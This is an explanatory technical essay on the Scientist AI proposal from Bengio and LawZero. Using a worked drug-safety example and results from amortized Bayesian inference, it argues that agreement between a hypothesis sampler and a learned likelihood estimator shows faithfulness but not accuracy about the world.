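# Agreement with a learned likelihood estimator versus accuracy about the world

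## The hypothesis sampler, the likelihood estimator and the check between them

A Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities, instead of acting to reach goals. The main published design comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own. The intended uses include scientific research and a guardrail that withholds an output when its estimated risk of harm is above a threshold. Both uses require accurate probabilities. If the estimated risk of an action is 1% when the true risk is 30%, the guardrail will let the action through.

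Such a system uses two kinds of trained network. A hypothesis sampler proposes hypotheses, and its developers want it to propose each one as often as the evidence warrants. A likelihood estimator estimates how probable the observed data would be if a given hypothesis were true. Engineers can test whether the two agree without knowing which hypothesis is true, which makes the test attractive. For the same reason, passing it does not show that the networks are accurate, since they may agree and both be wrong.

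### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The test comes from Bayesian statistics, which weighs hypotheses by how well they account for evidence. Suppose investigators consider three hypotheses about a new drug: it is harmless, it harms the liver, or it harms the liver only in people who drink alcohol. Before looking at any data, they assign these hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, called priors. The Scientist AI's prior favours theories with short descriptions. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

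Then several patients in a trial are reported to have raised liver enzymes. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of that trial result if the hypothesis were true. In this example, the correct likelihoods are 0.02 if the drug is harmless, 0.10 if it harms the liver and 0.05 if it harms the liver only when taken with alcohol. They need not add up to one, because each is the probability of the same result under a different hypothesis. They are all small because any trial result described in detail is improbable.

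Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The result is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.2 |
| Harms the liver | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.6 |
| Harms only with alcohol | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.2 |
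| Total | 1.0 | | 0.050 | 1.0 |

The total, 0.05, is the marginal likelihood, or the probability of the trial result averaged over all the hypotheses. The probability of the alcohol hypothesis stays at 0.2 because its likelihood equals that average. The trial has doubled the probability of plain liver damage and cut the probability of harmlessness by more than half.

A Bayesian system answers a question by averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Only one hypothesis implies that the drug can harm a patient who never drinks, and its probability is 0.6, so the answer for that patient is 0.6. Two hypotheses imply that the drug can harm a patient who drinks, and their probabilities add up to 0.8. Bengio and colleagues count this averaging among the design's safety advantages. A system that chose one of two equally good explanations might choose the one that predicts no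 harm, whereas an average over both still includes the possibility of harm.

### Why a network does the sampling

Three hypotheses fit in a table, but a science has too many to list. Causal graphs, for example, are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. The marginal likelihood is a sum over all the possible graphs. The theories of a Scientist AI are statements in ordinary or formal language with no limit on length, so the sum would have infinitely many terms.

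Statisticians have long avoided the sum over all hypotheses by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves from one hypothesis to a similar one and visits probable hypotheses more often. It chooses each step using only the product of prior and likelihood for the current and proposed hypotheses. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) explains that when clusters of good hypotheses are far apart, with poor ones in between, moving from one cluster to another can take exponentially long. The method also has to start again for every new dataset.

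Amortized inference moves most of that computation into training. Developers spend a long time training a network once, and it then answers each new query in a single quick computation. Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) say in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* that this cuts the time per problem from hours to a few seconds. A network can also pick up patterns that a random walk ignores. For example, if three clusters of good hypotheses sit at three corners of a square, the network may guess that a fourth sits at the remaining corner. But the guess can be wrong, and training can miss a cluster altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare finding all the clusters to finding every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter.

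Their preferred amortized sampler is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object in small steps, such as a causal graph one arrow at a time, and picks each step at random with probabilities that training adjusts. Developers supply a reward, which scores finished objects, and train the network to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the highest reward. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the drug hypotheses have rewards of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.010, and a perfectly trained GFlowNet proposes them in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1, which matches the posterior. Nobody has to compute the total reward, 0.05, which the network learns to estimate during training. Jain and colleagues report that the sampler came close to the exact posterior in a comparison on causal graphs. Those graphs are far smaller than theories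 of the world, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that the methods scale up.

### Why the likelihood is an estimate too

Someone has to supply a GFlowNet's reward. In the causal-graph experiments, the researchers chose statistical models whose likelihood has an exact formula. A theory written in words has no such formula, mainly because it leaves so much unspecified.

The alcohol hypothesis is a small example of the difficulty. It links damage to drinking but does not specify how many patients in the trial drank. Suppose the trial result would have a probability of 0.09 if most of them did and 0.01 if few did, and suppose the two cases are equally likely. The likelihood is then the average, 0.05. Averaging is easy with one unstated fact, but a real theory leaves thousands unstated, and the number of combinations to average over grows exponentially with the number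 of unstated facts.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues propose that the network that answers questions should also estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. Jain and colleagues describe a search for drug molecules that already used a learned reward. Simulating how well one molecule binds to its target took several minutes, so the researchers trained a second network on 300,000 simulated scores and used its output as the reward. The sampler's reward was therefore an approximation of a simulation.

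When the likelihoods are estimated, there are two posteriors. The exact posterior, which the 2026 Scientist AI paper writes as P_n, comes from the stated prior and correctly computed likelihoods. The estimator's posterior comes from the same prior and the estimated likelihoods. Bengio and colleagues expect the two to differ systematically, because a network of limited size will tend to underestimate the likelihood of a theory that requires a lot of computation. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but the network could not work out its predictions for them, so the estimator's posterior would favour theories of chemistry there and theories of biology for still larger systems. They present this as a reasonable division of labour, and it may well be one. It also means that a theory's probability under the estimator's posterior depends partly on how easily the estimator can handle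 the theory.

### The 2025 design

The 2025 design has a world model and an inference machine. The world model is the hypothesis sampler, which takes observations and generates theories about causes and effects, each with a probability meant to approximate its posterior. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, approximating the average over theories that gave 0.6 and 0.8 for the drug.

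Developers would train the inference machine largely on synthetic examples that the world model generates. The argument for this is that a short set of rules can have many consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while strong play takes a large network and a great many practice games, which a computer can generate from the rules. A compact theory of the world could likewise yield as many practice examples as the developers have the computing power to generate.

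The inference machine is also the likelihood estimator. Its likelihoods determine which theories the world model favours, and those theories generate the examples on which the inference machine trains. The theories also have to explain real observations, which developers can add to the inference machine's training. Even so, the estimator in this design is not independent of the sampler, and an error in one can pass into the other and back.

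### The 2026 design

LawZero's 2026 design changes the names of the components and gives most of the responsibility to the estimator. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". According to the paper, the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments without doing harm, as long as the estimator assesses them neutrally. The paper compares this arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison fits the division of roles but is weaker as a source of confidence, because a proof verifier follows fixed rules that people can inspect, while the estimator is a network that learned its answers from data.

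*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the full technical account. It calls the estimator the Predictor, written Q, and the generator the Explainer. The Predictor is trained on records that separate people's claims from measured facts. Given a statement and a context, it returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output might be 0.05.

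The Predictor can answer directly or with the Explainer's help. Suppose the question is whether a certain patient on the drug will suffer liver damage. The Explainer might propose two relevant statements, that the drug harms only with alcohol and that the patient drinks. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system randomly sets each to true or false according to those probabilities. It then computes the Predictor's probability of liver damage given those values, repeats the procedure with other draws and other proposed statements, and averages the results. The Explainer chooses which statements to consider, but every probability comes from the Predictor.

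This makes the hypothesis sampler harder to locate than in the 2025 design. By definition, the Explainer must propose statements relevant to a query, but it need not propose them in proportion to their posterior probability. The probability of a complete hypothesis therefore comes from both the Explainer's choice of statements and the Predictor's truth values. The Predictor also serves as the likelihood estimator, with the hypothesis as context and the data as the statement to assess.

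The Explainer and the Predictor are not independent here either. The Predictor also depends on the Explainer, because the Explainer's proposals determine which unobserved statements the Predictor trains on. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the Explainer "not an independent source of truth". A check for agreement in the 2026 design would largely compare some of the Predictor's answers with its other answers.

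### The agreement check

Write q(h | D) for the probability with which the sampler proposes hypothesis h given the data D. The sampler matches the estimator's posterior when q is proportional to the prior times the estimated likelihood. In logarithms:

log q(h | D) − log prior(h) − log estimated likelihood(D | h) = the same number for every h

The number is the negative log marginal likelihood. Nobody has to compute it in advance, because the check only tests whether it is the same for every hypothesis.

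In the drug example, suppose the estimator gives the correct likelihoods and the sampler proposes "harmless" with probability 0.2, "harms the liver" with 0.6 and "harms only with alcohol" with 0.2. Dividing each probability by that hypothesis's prior times its likelihood gives 20 every time, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00. The pair passes the check because the three values are equal. Now suppose a badly trained sampler proposes the same hypotheses with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The logarithms become 3.69, 2.59 and 3.00. They now differ, which shows that the sampler proposes "harmless" too often, where the value is too high, and "harms the liver" too seldom, where it is too low.

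A hypothesis written in words can be phrased in many ways. "The drug damages the liver" and "the drug is toxic to the liver" should count as one hypothesis. The check must therefore use the sampler's total probability over all equivalent wordings, and someone or something has to decide which wordings are equivalent. Bengio and colleagues note that different descriptions of a causal model can mean the same thing and that the system would have to learn to recognise when they do.

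Published work in statistics has already used the formula to train networks. Schmitt and colleagues call the condition self-consistency. They draw a few parameter values (the hypotheses of a statistical model), compute the log ratio for each, and add the variance of the results to the training loss as a penalty. This worked even when the likelihood was a learned network. On one standard test problem, a pair of networks trained with the penalty on 512 simulated examples did as well as a pair trained without it on 4,096. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) extended the penalty to real observations whose true parameters are unknown, and found large gains from as few as four such observations.

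In both papers, a simulator supported these successes by producing data from known parameters, and the networks trained on those pairs as well as on the consistency penalty. A Scientist AI would lack this support because no simulator produces true theories of the world together with the data they give rise to. The synthetic examples in the 2025 design come from the system's own world model.

The Scientist AI papers specify part of this check. The 2025 paper states the sampler's target, prior times likelihood, and a family of training losses that reach zero only when the sampler hits that target. For a GFlowNet, zero loss and a constant log ratio are the same condition. The 2026 paper requires a training objective, J, that is zero at the exact posterior and positive everywhere else, but gives no formula for it. Bengio and colleagues also expect J to penalise explanations whose stated probabilities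 are inconsistent with each other. Running the log ratio as a separate audit of finished networks, with the estimator's output in place of the true likelihood, is a reconstruction from these targets and from the statistical papers. The audit is weaker than J because it passes any two networks that match, while an objective that met the 2026 requirement would reach zero only at the exact posterior.

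### Faithfulness and accuracy

Someone who reports that a Scientist AI has passed the check could be claiming either of two things. The first is faithfulness, meaning that the sampler's probabilities are close to the estimator's posterior. This claim concerns only two networks and a stated prior, and the log ratio is direct evidence for it. The second is accuracy, meaning that the system's answers are close to what is true, or to P*, the unknown probabilities that govern events and the collection of data. This claim is about the world (here, the liver) as well as the networks.

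A faithful sampler can give inaccurate answers even when no component is at fault. Suppose the drug is harmless and the trial, by chance, produced a result that had a probability of 0.02. The estimator's likelihoods are all correct, the sampler matches them perfectly, and the log ratio is 3.00 for every hypothesis. The system still gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the drug harms the liver. That probability follows correctly from the prior and the trial, but the hypothesis is false. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exact posterior can be mistaken when the data are few, the prior is bad or the hypotheses are inadequate, and they state their safety result relative to P_n, not P*. If the estimator's likelihoods are wrong, its posterior also differs from P_n, and a faithful sampler reproduces that error.

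## What agreement between the two proves

### Three gaps between an answer and the world

The probability that the drug can harm a patient who drinks may differ depending on whether it comes from averaging over the sampler's hypotheses, from the estimator's posterior, or from the exact posterior P_n. All three may also differ from the world's probability, P*. The system reports the sampler's average, although its users want to know P*.

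By the triangle inequality, a direct route is never longer than one with stops along the way. So the total error cannot exceed the sum of the steps:

|sampler − world| ≤ |sampler − estimator's posterior| + |estimator's posterior − exact posterior| + |exact posterior − world|

The terms on the right are the sampler gap, the estimator gap and the world gap. Imperfect training of the sampler causes the sampler gap, and wrong likelihoods cause the estimator gap. The world gap comes from scarce or unlucky data, a bad prior, or misspecification, which means that no hypothesis under consideration describes how the data arose. The agreement check measures only the sampler gap.

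Statisticians separate the sampler gap from the estimator gap. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) studies a network that replaces an exact model of how parameters produce data, and a second network that approximates the resulting posterior. It attributes part of the total error to each network and recommends making the first accurate enough that it contributes comparatively little. Engineers can follow that advice when they have the exact model to compare the first network with.

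The world gap remains even when both of these gaps are closed. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2* that a converged Markov chain Monte Carlo run returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that posterior represents reality poorly. More computation should likewise bring the Predictor closer to P_n, but Bengio and colleagues leave open whether P_n identifies the relevant hazards.

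In the 2025 design, any error that the inference machine makes in averaging over the hypotheses would come on top of the three gaps.

### Why a wrong estimator can pass

The check uses only the sampler's probabilities, the prior and the estimated likelihoods, so its result would be the same whatever the correct likelihoods were.

Suppose the estimator swaps the likelihoods for two of the drug hypotheses. It gives the trial result a likelihood of 0.10 if the drug is harmless and 0.02 if it harms the liver, but the correct values are 0.02 and 0.10. Its likelihood for the alcohol hypothesis is correct. The developers then train a sampler to match this estimator perfectly.

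| Hypothesis | Prior | Correct likelihood | Estimated likelihood | Exact posterior | Estimator's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.758 |
| Harms the liver | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.091 |
| Harms only with alcohol | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.152 |

The sampler proposes the hypotheses with the probabilities in the last column. The log ratio is 2.72 for all three, so the pair passes. The system reports a 24% chance that the drug can harm a patient who drinks, but the correct figure is 80%. A guardrail with a threshold of 50% would let the drug through.

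The same construction works for any error. If we multiply each estimated likelihood by a positive factor g(h), which can differ between hypotheses, and retrain the sampler to match, log g(h) appears in both the sampler's log probability and the log estimated likelihood. The check subtracts one from the other, so log g(h) cancels. (If there are infinitely many hypotheses, the new marginal likelihood must stay finite.) In the drug example, g is 5 for harmlessness, 1/5 for liver damage and 1 for the alcohol hypothesis.

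Nothing restricts g to small or plausible errors. For any posterior that gives some probability to every hypothesis the prior allows, one can work out the factors that produce it. If the hypotheses disagree about whether the drug can harm a patient, a system that passes could report any probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, when the likelihood is known, their consistency penalty reaches its minimum only if the sampler equals the exact posterior. They also point out that when both networks are learned, any matching pair reaches the minimum. Their example is a sampler that always returns the prior, paired with an estimator that gives every hypothesis the same likelihood. In the drug case, that sampler would propose the hypotheses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the trial found. If the estimator's likelihood were 0.05 throughout, the log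 ratio would be 3.00 for each hypothesis, the same as for the correct pair, so the size of the constant would not reveal the error either.

Repeating the check on more datasets does not solve the problem. A proper estimator's likelihoods for one hypothesis must add up to one over all possible datasets, which limits the choice of g. But any estimator that meets this condition passes the check on every dataset once the sampler matches it. Consistency tests of language-model forecasts have the same weakness, as does any other test that compares a system's answers only with one another.

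### How far an estimator's errors carry

Although the check cannot measure the estimator gap, simple algebra limits how large the gap can be for a given error in the likelihoods. Write the estimated likelihood of each hypothesis as

estimated likelihood(h) = c × correct likelihood(h) × exp(ε(h))

where c is the same for every hypothesis and every ε(h) lies between −e and e. The factor c is harmless, because Bayes' rule divides by a total that contains it too. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) show that two log-likelihoods give the same posterior only when they differ by a constant. Any other error therefore changes the posterior.

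Now take any event that depends on which hypothesis is true, such as "the drug can harm a patient who drinks". Its odds are the total of prior times likelihood over the hypotheses that imply the event, divided by the same total over the rest. The estimator's errors can multiply the numerator by at most c × exp(e) and the denominator by no less than c × exp(−e). The c cancels, which leaves

estimated odds ≤ exp(2e) × exact odds

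The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the estimated odds are at least exp(−2e) times the exact odds. The bound also holds when each hypothesis only makes an event more or less probable, as long as the system has those probabilities right.

In the drug example, the largest error is a factor of 5, so e is log 5 (about 1.61) and exp(2e) is 25. The odds of harm to a drinker fall from 4 to 0.32, a factor of 12.5. The odds of plain liver damage relative to harmlessness fall from 3 to 0.12, the full factor of 25.

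Smaller errors change the probability much less. If e is 0.1, so that each likelihood is within about 10% of its correct value, the estimate for a correct probability of 80% must fall between 77% and 83%. If e is 0.5, the range is 60% to 92%. Turning a correct risk of 30% into an estimate of 1% requires shifting the odds by a factor of about 42. The likelihoods would have to be 6.5 times too high for the safe hypotheses and 6.5 times too low for the harmful ones.

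The likelihood of a large dataset is a product over many observations, so small errors can multiply into a factor of 6.5. An estimator that is 1% too high per observation under one hypothesis and 1% too low under another will be off by a factor of about 6.5 in each direction after 190 observations. The evidence also accumulates, so the result depends on whether it grows faster than the error. If each observation favours the true hypothesis by 5% on average, a 2% bias towards the false one slows learning but doesn't reverse it. If the observations favour the truth by only 1%, the same bias outweighs the evidence, and more data makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

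*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) proves a bound that allows the error to differ between hypotheses. If the likelihoods are scaled so that none exceeds one, the probability of any event can shift by at most the prior-weighted average size of the log-likelihood error, divided by the marginal likelihood. Suppose the estimator's log-likelihood is 0.1 too high for harmlessness, 0.1 too low for liver damage and correct for the alcohol hypothesis. The average error is 0.08 and the scaled marginal likelihood is 0.5, so no probability can shift by more than 0.16. The largest actual shift is 0.04. Because this bound uses an average, it can stay small even when the estimator is badly wrong about a few hypotheses with very low priors, unlike the exp(2e) bound.

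When the data rule out most of what the prior allowed, the marginal likelihood is small, and dividing by it makes the bound loose. Cvetković and Lie also derive lower bounds on the shift. They conclude from these that posteriors do in general become more sensitive to likelihood errors as the data narrow them down, so the looseness is not just a weakness of the proof. A Scientist AI that had learned a great deal from its data would therefore need a more accurate estimator than one that had learned little.

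Other results cover likelihoods approximated by a fitted model. *Posterior Consistency for Gaussian Process Approximations of Bayesian Posterior Distributions* (2016) uses a Gaussian process, an interpolation method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. One step in the argument assumes that the largest uncertainty shrinks to zero as the approximation improves. *Neural network surrogates with uncertainty quantification for inverse problems* (2026) bounds the posterior error for neural networks. Its proof uses the ratio of the likelihoods with and without the network, which plays the role of g(h) above.

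These theorems convert an error in the likelihood into an error in the posterior, but using them requires knowing the likelihood error. Engineers who approximate a simulator can measure that error by running the simulator. That isn't possible for a theory written in words, because nobody has the correct likelihood to compare with.

### How well the check measures the sampler gap

By the same algebra, the check's result also bounds the sampler gap. If the largest and smallest log ratios differ by r, the sampler's odds for any event are within a factor of exp(r) of the odds under the estimator's posterior. The badly trained drug sampler, paired with the correct estimator, had an r of 1.10, so its odds could be wrong by a factor of at most 3. Its odds of harm to a drinker were 1.5 instead of the correct 4.

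This bound requires the log ratio of every hypothesis. When there are too many hypotheses to list, an audit can test only some of them, and how it chooses them matters. Schmitt et al. and Mishra et al. draw theirs from the sampler, because they expect the largest inconsistencies among the hypotheses to which it assigns high probability. But their theorems require a selection method that could pick any hypothesis possible under the posterior.

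A sampler can pass an audit of its own proposals even if it never proposes one of the hypotheses. Suppose the drug estimator is correct, and the sampler proposes "harmless" half the time and "harms only with alcohol" the other half, but never proposes "harms the liver". The log ratio is 3.91 for both proposed hypotheses, so the audit shows perfect agreement, although the missing hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.6. To detect the omission, auditors would need to add hypotheses from another source, such as the prior, a separate search or human experts.

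### When disagreement is nearer the truth

A failed check shows that the sampler and the estimator cannot both be right, but not which of them is wrong. For example, the earlier estimator that confused harmlessness with liver damage could be paired with three samplers.

| Sampler | Probability of harmless / harms / harms with alcohol | Log ratios | Reported chance of harm to a drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
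| Matches the wrong estimator | 0.758 / 0.091 / 0.152 | 2.72, 2.72, 2.72 | 24% |
| Badly trained | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 2.08, 4.20, 3.00 | 60% |
| Matches the exact posterior | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 1.39, 4.61, 3.00 | 80% |

The sampler that gives the correct answer has the most uneven log ratios, and the only one that passes gives the worst answer. If the developers kept training the badly trained sampler until it passed, its answer would move from 60% to 24%, further from the correct 80%.

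This can happen because the triangle inequality gives only an upper bound on the total error, and gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. The estimator gap and the world gap can cancel too. If the drug is harmless and the trial result was bad luck, the wrong estimator's 24% is closer to the truth than the exact posterior's 80%. But developers cannot rely on the gaps cancelling. A failed check is a reason to examine both networks before deciding which to retrain, but it is not evidence that the sampler is right where the estimator is wrong.

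### What a pass is good for

Passing the check makes errors easier to trace. Suppose doctors discover that the 24% figure was far too low. If the check covered the relevant hypotheses and the pair passed, the sampler correctly combined the prior with the estimated likelihoods, so the error must come from the estimator, the prior, the data, or the list of hypotheses the prior covers.

Each of these is easier to examine than a sampler's weights. The estimator's likelihood of 0.10 for harmlessness implies that one trial in ten would give this result if the drug did nothing. A liver specialist could test that against records of patients who took a placebo. If the sampler had not matched the estimator, correcting the likelihood might not have changed the answer.

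Passing the agreement check also lets evidence about the estimator count as evidence about the system. If the log ratios vary by at most r and the estimator's log-likelihood errors are at most e, the sampler's odds are within a factor exp(r + 2e) of the exact posterior's. The check gives r, but e has to come from other evidence. Without a limit on r, even a perfect estimator would not guarantee anything about the answers.

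### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians can test for the sampler gap and the estimator gap together by using cases where they know the right answer. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) draw a "true" parameter value from the prior, simulate data from it, and check where that value falls among the values the algorithm infers from those data.

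A simulator introduced by Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, makes the procedure easy to picture. It takes the angle at which someone throws a ball and returns the distance the ball travels, with some randomness from wind and measurement. To test a sampler that infers angles from distances, the tester would do the following:

1. Draw an angle from the prior and simulate one throw.
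2. Give the sampler only the distance, and have it propose 100 angles.
3. Count how many of the 100 are smaller than the angle actually used, which gives a rank from 0 to 100.
4. Repeat many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the sampler draws from the exact posterior, the real angle is statistically indistinguishable from the 100 proposed ones, so every rank is equally likely and the plot is flat. A U shape means the inferred distributions are too narrow, so the real value often falls outside them. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are shifted to one side.

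Talts and colleagues tried the method on known faults, using 100 draws per simulation and, in most experiments, 10,000 simulations. In one, they drew the true values from a prior ten times as wide as the prior in the analysis, and the U shape appeared as expected. In another, a popular fast approximation systematically underestimated a regression slope. In a third, which mapped HIV prevalence in Kenya, each run took so much computation that they used only 1,000 simulations. The plot of ranks looked flat, and a small bias showed up only in a more sensitive plot of cumulative frequencies. A reassuring result may therefore mean only that the test used too few simulations.

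The method's main limitation is that the true values it checks against come from the model itself. Talts and colleagues present it as a test of computation, and it cannot show that the model is rich enough to capture reality. If the ball simulator left out the wind, a sampler could produce perfectly flat ranks and still misjudge real throws.

A flat plot does not prove that the computation is right, either. Kühmichel and colleagues describe such tests as necessary but not sufficient. The sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior also produces a flat plot, because the real angle and the 100 proposed angles all come from the same distribution, which makes the ranks uniform. If this sampler were paired with an estimator that gives every hypothesis the same likelihood, it would pass both the agreement check and simulation-based calibration without having learned anything from the data.

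The test also needs a source of data, which is a problem for a Scientist AI. If developers used the estimator to generate data under each hypothesis, they would be assuming that its likelihoods are correct. The sampler that matched the wrong drug estimator would be well calibrated on those data, and the test would again measure only the sampler gap. Measuring the estimator gap requires data from a simulator that is independent of the estimator, and a Scientist AI would not have one.

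### Self-consistency training when the likelihood is learned

In the experiments closest to a Scientist AI, Schmitt and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues trained a sampler and a likelihood network jointly, using the consistency penalty. The penalty usually brought the sampler closer to the exact posterior, although a sampler and likelihood network that match each other can still be arbitrarily wrong.

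In one experiment, Schmitt and colleagues used simulated time series of 160 values, which make the likelihood hard to learn. They trained the networks on 2,048 simulated examples and measured the distance from the sampler's output to a reference posterior computed by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The distance was 0.88 without the penalty. With the penalty, it was 0.78 when they compared 5 parameter values at a time and 0.54 when they compared 100.

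They also examined the likelihood network on a standard test problem whose posterior has two crescent-shaped clusters. With 4,096 training examples, the average log-likelihood it gave to data under the true parameters was 3.90 with the penalty and 2.91 without, where higher is better. With 512 examples there was no difference. They also report a much larger improvement in the spread of the marginal-likelihood estimates, which fell from 10.21 to 1.14 on a log scale. This is weaker evidence because the penalty trains the networks to reduce that spread, and two networks that were wrong but consistent with each other would bring it to zero.

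In an experiment on real biological data, researchers trained the networks on 512 simulations from a model of how the activity of a gene called Hes1 rises and falls in cells. The penalty improved the sampler's results in simulation-based calibration, but predictions fit laboratory measurements about equally well with and without it. So the networks came closer to the model's posterior without visibly describing the cells any better.

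Schmitt and colleagues also tested whether a bad likelihood network would make the sampler less accurate. They repeated the Hes1 experiment with a likelihood network restricted to linear functions, deliberately too simple for the task, and found no substantial loss of accuracy in the sampler. This is reassuring, but their sampler also learned from the simulator's correct pairs, whereas the drug sampler that moved from 60% to 24% learned only from the estimator.

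Mishra and colleagues compared known and learned likelihoods on the task of estimating ten averages from noisy data. They trained the networks on 1,024 simulated examples centred on zero and applied the penalty to 32 further observations centred on 3, without giving the networks the true averages for those 32. They then tested on observations centred as far out as 11. Without the penalty, the sampler failed completely on observations centred on 2 or beyond. With the penalty and the known likelihood, it stayed close to the exact posterior even far from all the training data. With a learned likelihood, the penalty still helped, but the results were further from the exact posterior, and the error in the sampler's uncertainty estimates reversed direction.

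A known likelihood, unlike a learned one, adds no estimation error. Another experiment with a known likelihood modeled air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. There, the penalty cut the average error in one key parameter from 0.153 to 0.001. That error was again measured against a posterior from Markov chain Monte Carlo, so the result reflects agreement with a statistical model of air traffic, not the accuracy of that model.

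Mishra and colleagues conclude that learned likelihoods are not yet as robust as known ones. A plausible reason is that both networks in the test with ten averages learned from the same simulated examples. Far from those examples, the penalty could still make the sampler agree with the likelihood network, but neither network had correct pairs to learn from.

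## Errors in the estimator that the sampler seeks out

An estimator whose errors average to zero can still bias a faithful sampler's proposals. The sampler proposes a hypothesis more often when the estimator overestimates its likelihood and less often when the estimator underestimates it, so overestimated hypotheses make up more than their share of the proposals. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

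### The selection effect

Suppose a very large number of hypotheses have the same prior and the same correct likelihood, so the exact posterior gives them equal probability. The estimator's log-likelihood for each hypothesis is off by an error ε, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The estimator's posterior then gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to exp(ε).

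The share of hypotheses with error ε is proportional to exp(−ε²/2s²). Multiplying this by the weight exp(ε) gives the distribution of errors among the sampler's proposals:

exp(−ε²/2s²) × exp(ε) = exp(s²/2) × exp(−(ε − s²)²/2s²)

The result is another normal distribution with standard deviation s, but its mean is s².

When s = 2, the average error among the proposals is 4 nats. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the estimator typically overstates a proposal's likelihood by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. Only 2.3% of the hypotheses have errors above 4 nats, but they make up half of the proposals. The average error grows with the square of s, so it is small for an accurate estimator. The factor is 1.3 when s = 0.5 and about 8,100 when s = 3.

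The agreement check cannot detect any of this, because the sampler matches the estimator perfectly.

Jain and colleagues recommend sampling in proportion to a reward partly because estimates of how well a molecule binds contain both systematic and random errors, so a varied set of candidates is safer than a single top scorer. Sampling does reduce the expected error. Among a million otherwise equal hypotheses with s = 2, the highest-scoring one would have an error of about 10 nats, while the sampler's proposals would have an average error of 4.

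The derivation still holds if the correct likelihoods differ, as long as the errors are independent of them. Hypotheses drawn from the exact posterior would then have a mean error of 0, and those drawn from the estimator's posterior would have a mean error of s². The second result also requires many plausible hypotheses. Among 1,000 equally probable hypotheses with s = 5, the largest error is usually around 16 nats, so the average cannot reach the 25 that the formula gives. If the data leave only one plausible hypothesis, the sampler has no others to choose from, and that hypothesis's error is as likely to be negative as positive. An error that all the hypotheses share still cancels out.

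### When the overstatement changes an answer

The system's answer can be nearly correct even when the estimator has overstated the likelihood of almost every hypothesis that the sampler proposes. Suppose many hypotheses imply that a drug is harmful, many imply that it is harmless, and s is the same for both groups. The errors multiply the total weight of each group by about exp(s²/2), so the two factors cancel and the system's probability of harm is nearly correct. A scientist who looked at a few proposals to see how well they explain the data would still be misled by the full factor of 55.

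The factors no longer cancel if the errors vary more in one group. Suppose s is 2 for the harmless hypotheses and 1 for the harmful ones. The errors multiply the weight of the first group by exp(2) and that of the second by exp(0.5), which divides the odds of harm by about 4.5. A correct 80% probability of harm becomes 47%, even though the average log-likelihood error is zero in both groups. This could happen if one group contained more unfamiliar theories, whose likelihoods would be harder to estimate.

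### Why experiments on reward models apply

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models trained with human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ.

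Write π₀(x) for the original model's probability of response x, π(x) for the trained model's and r(x) for the reward. Training maximises

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The probabilities must add up to one. Setting the derivative for each π(x) to zero under that constraint gives

log π(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β = the same number for every x

The agreement check tests this condition, with r(x)/β as the estimated log-likelihood. Rearranging the condition gives π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) identifies this as a posterior, with the original model as the prior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same description to rewards from automatic correctness checks.

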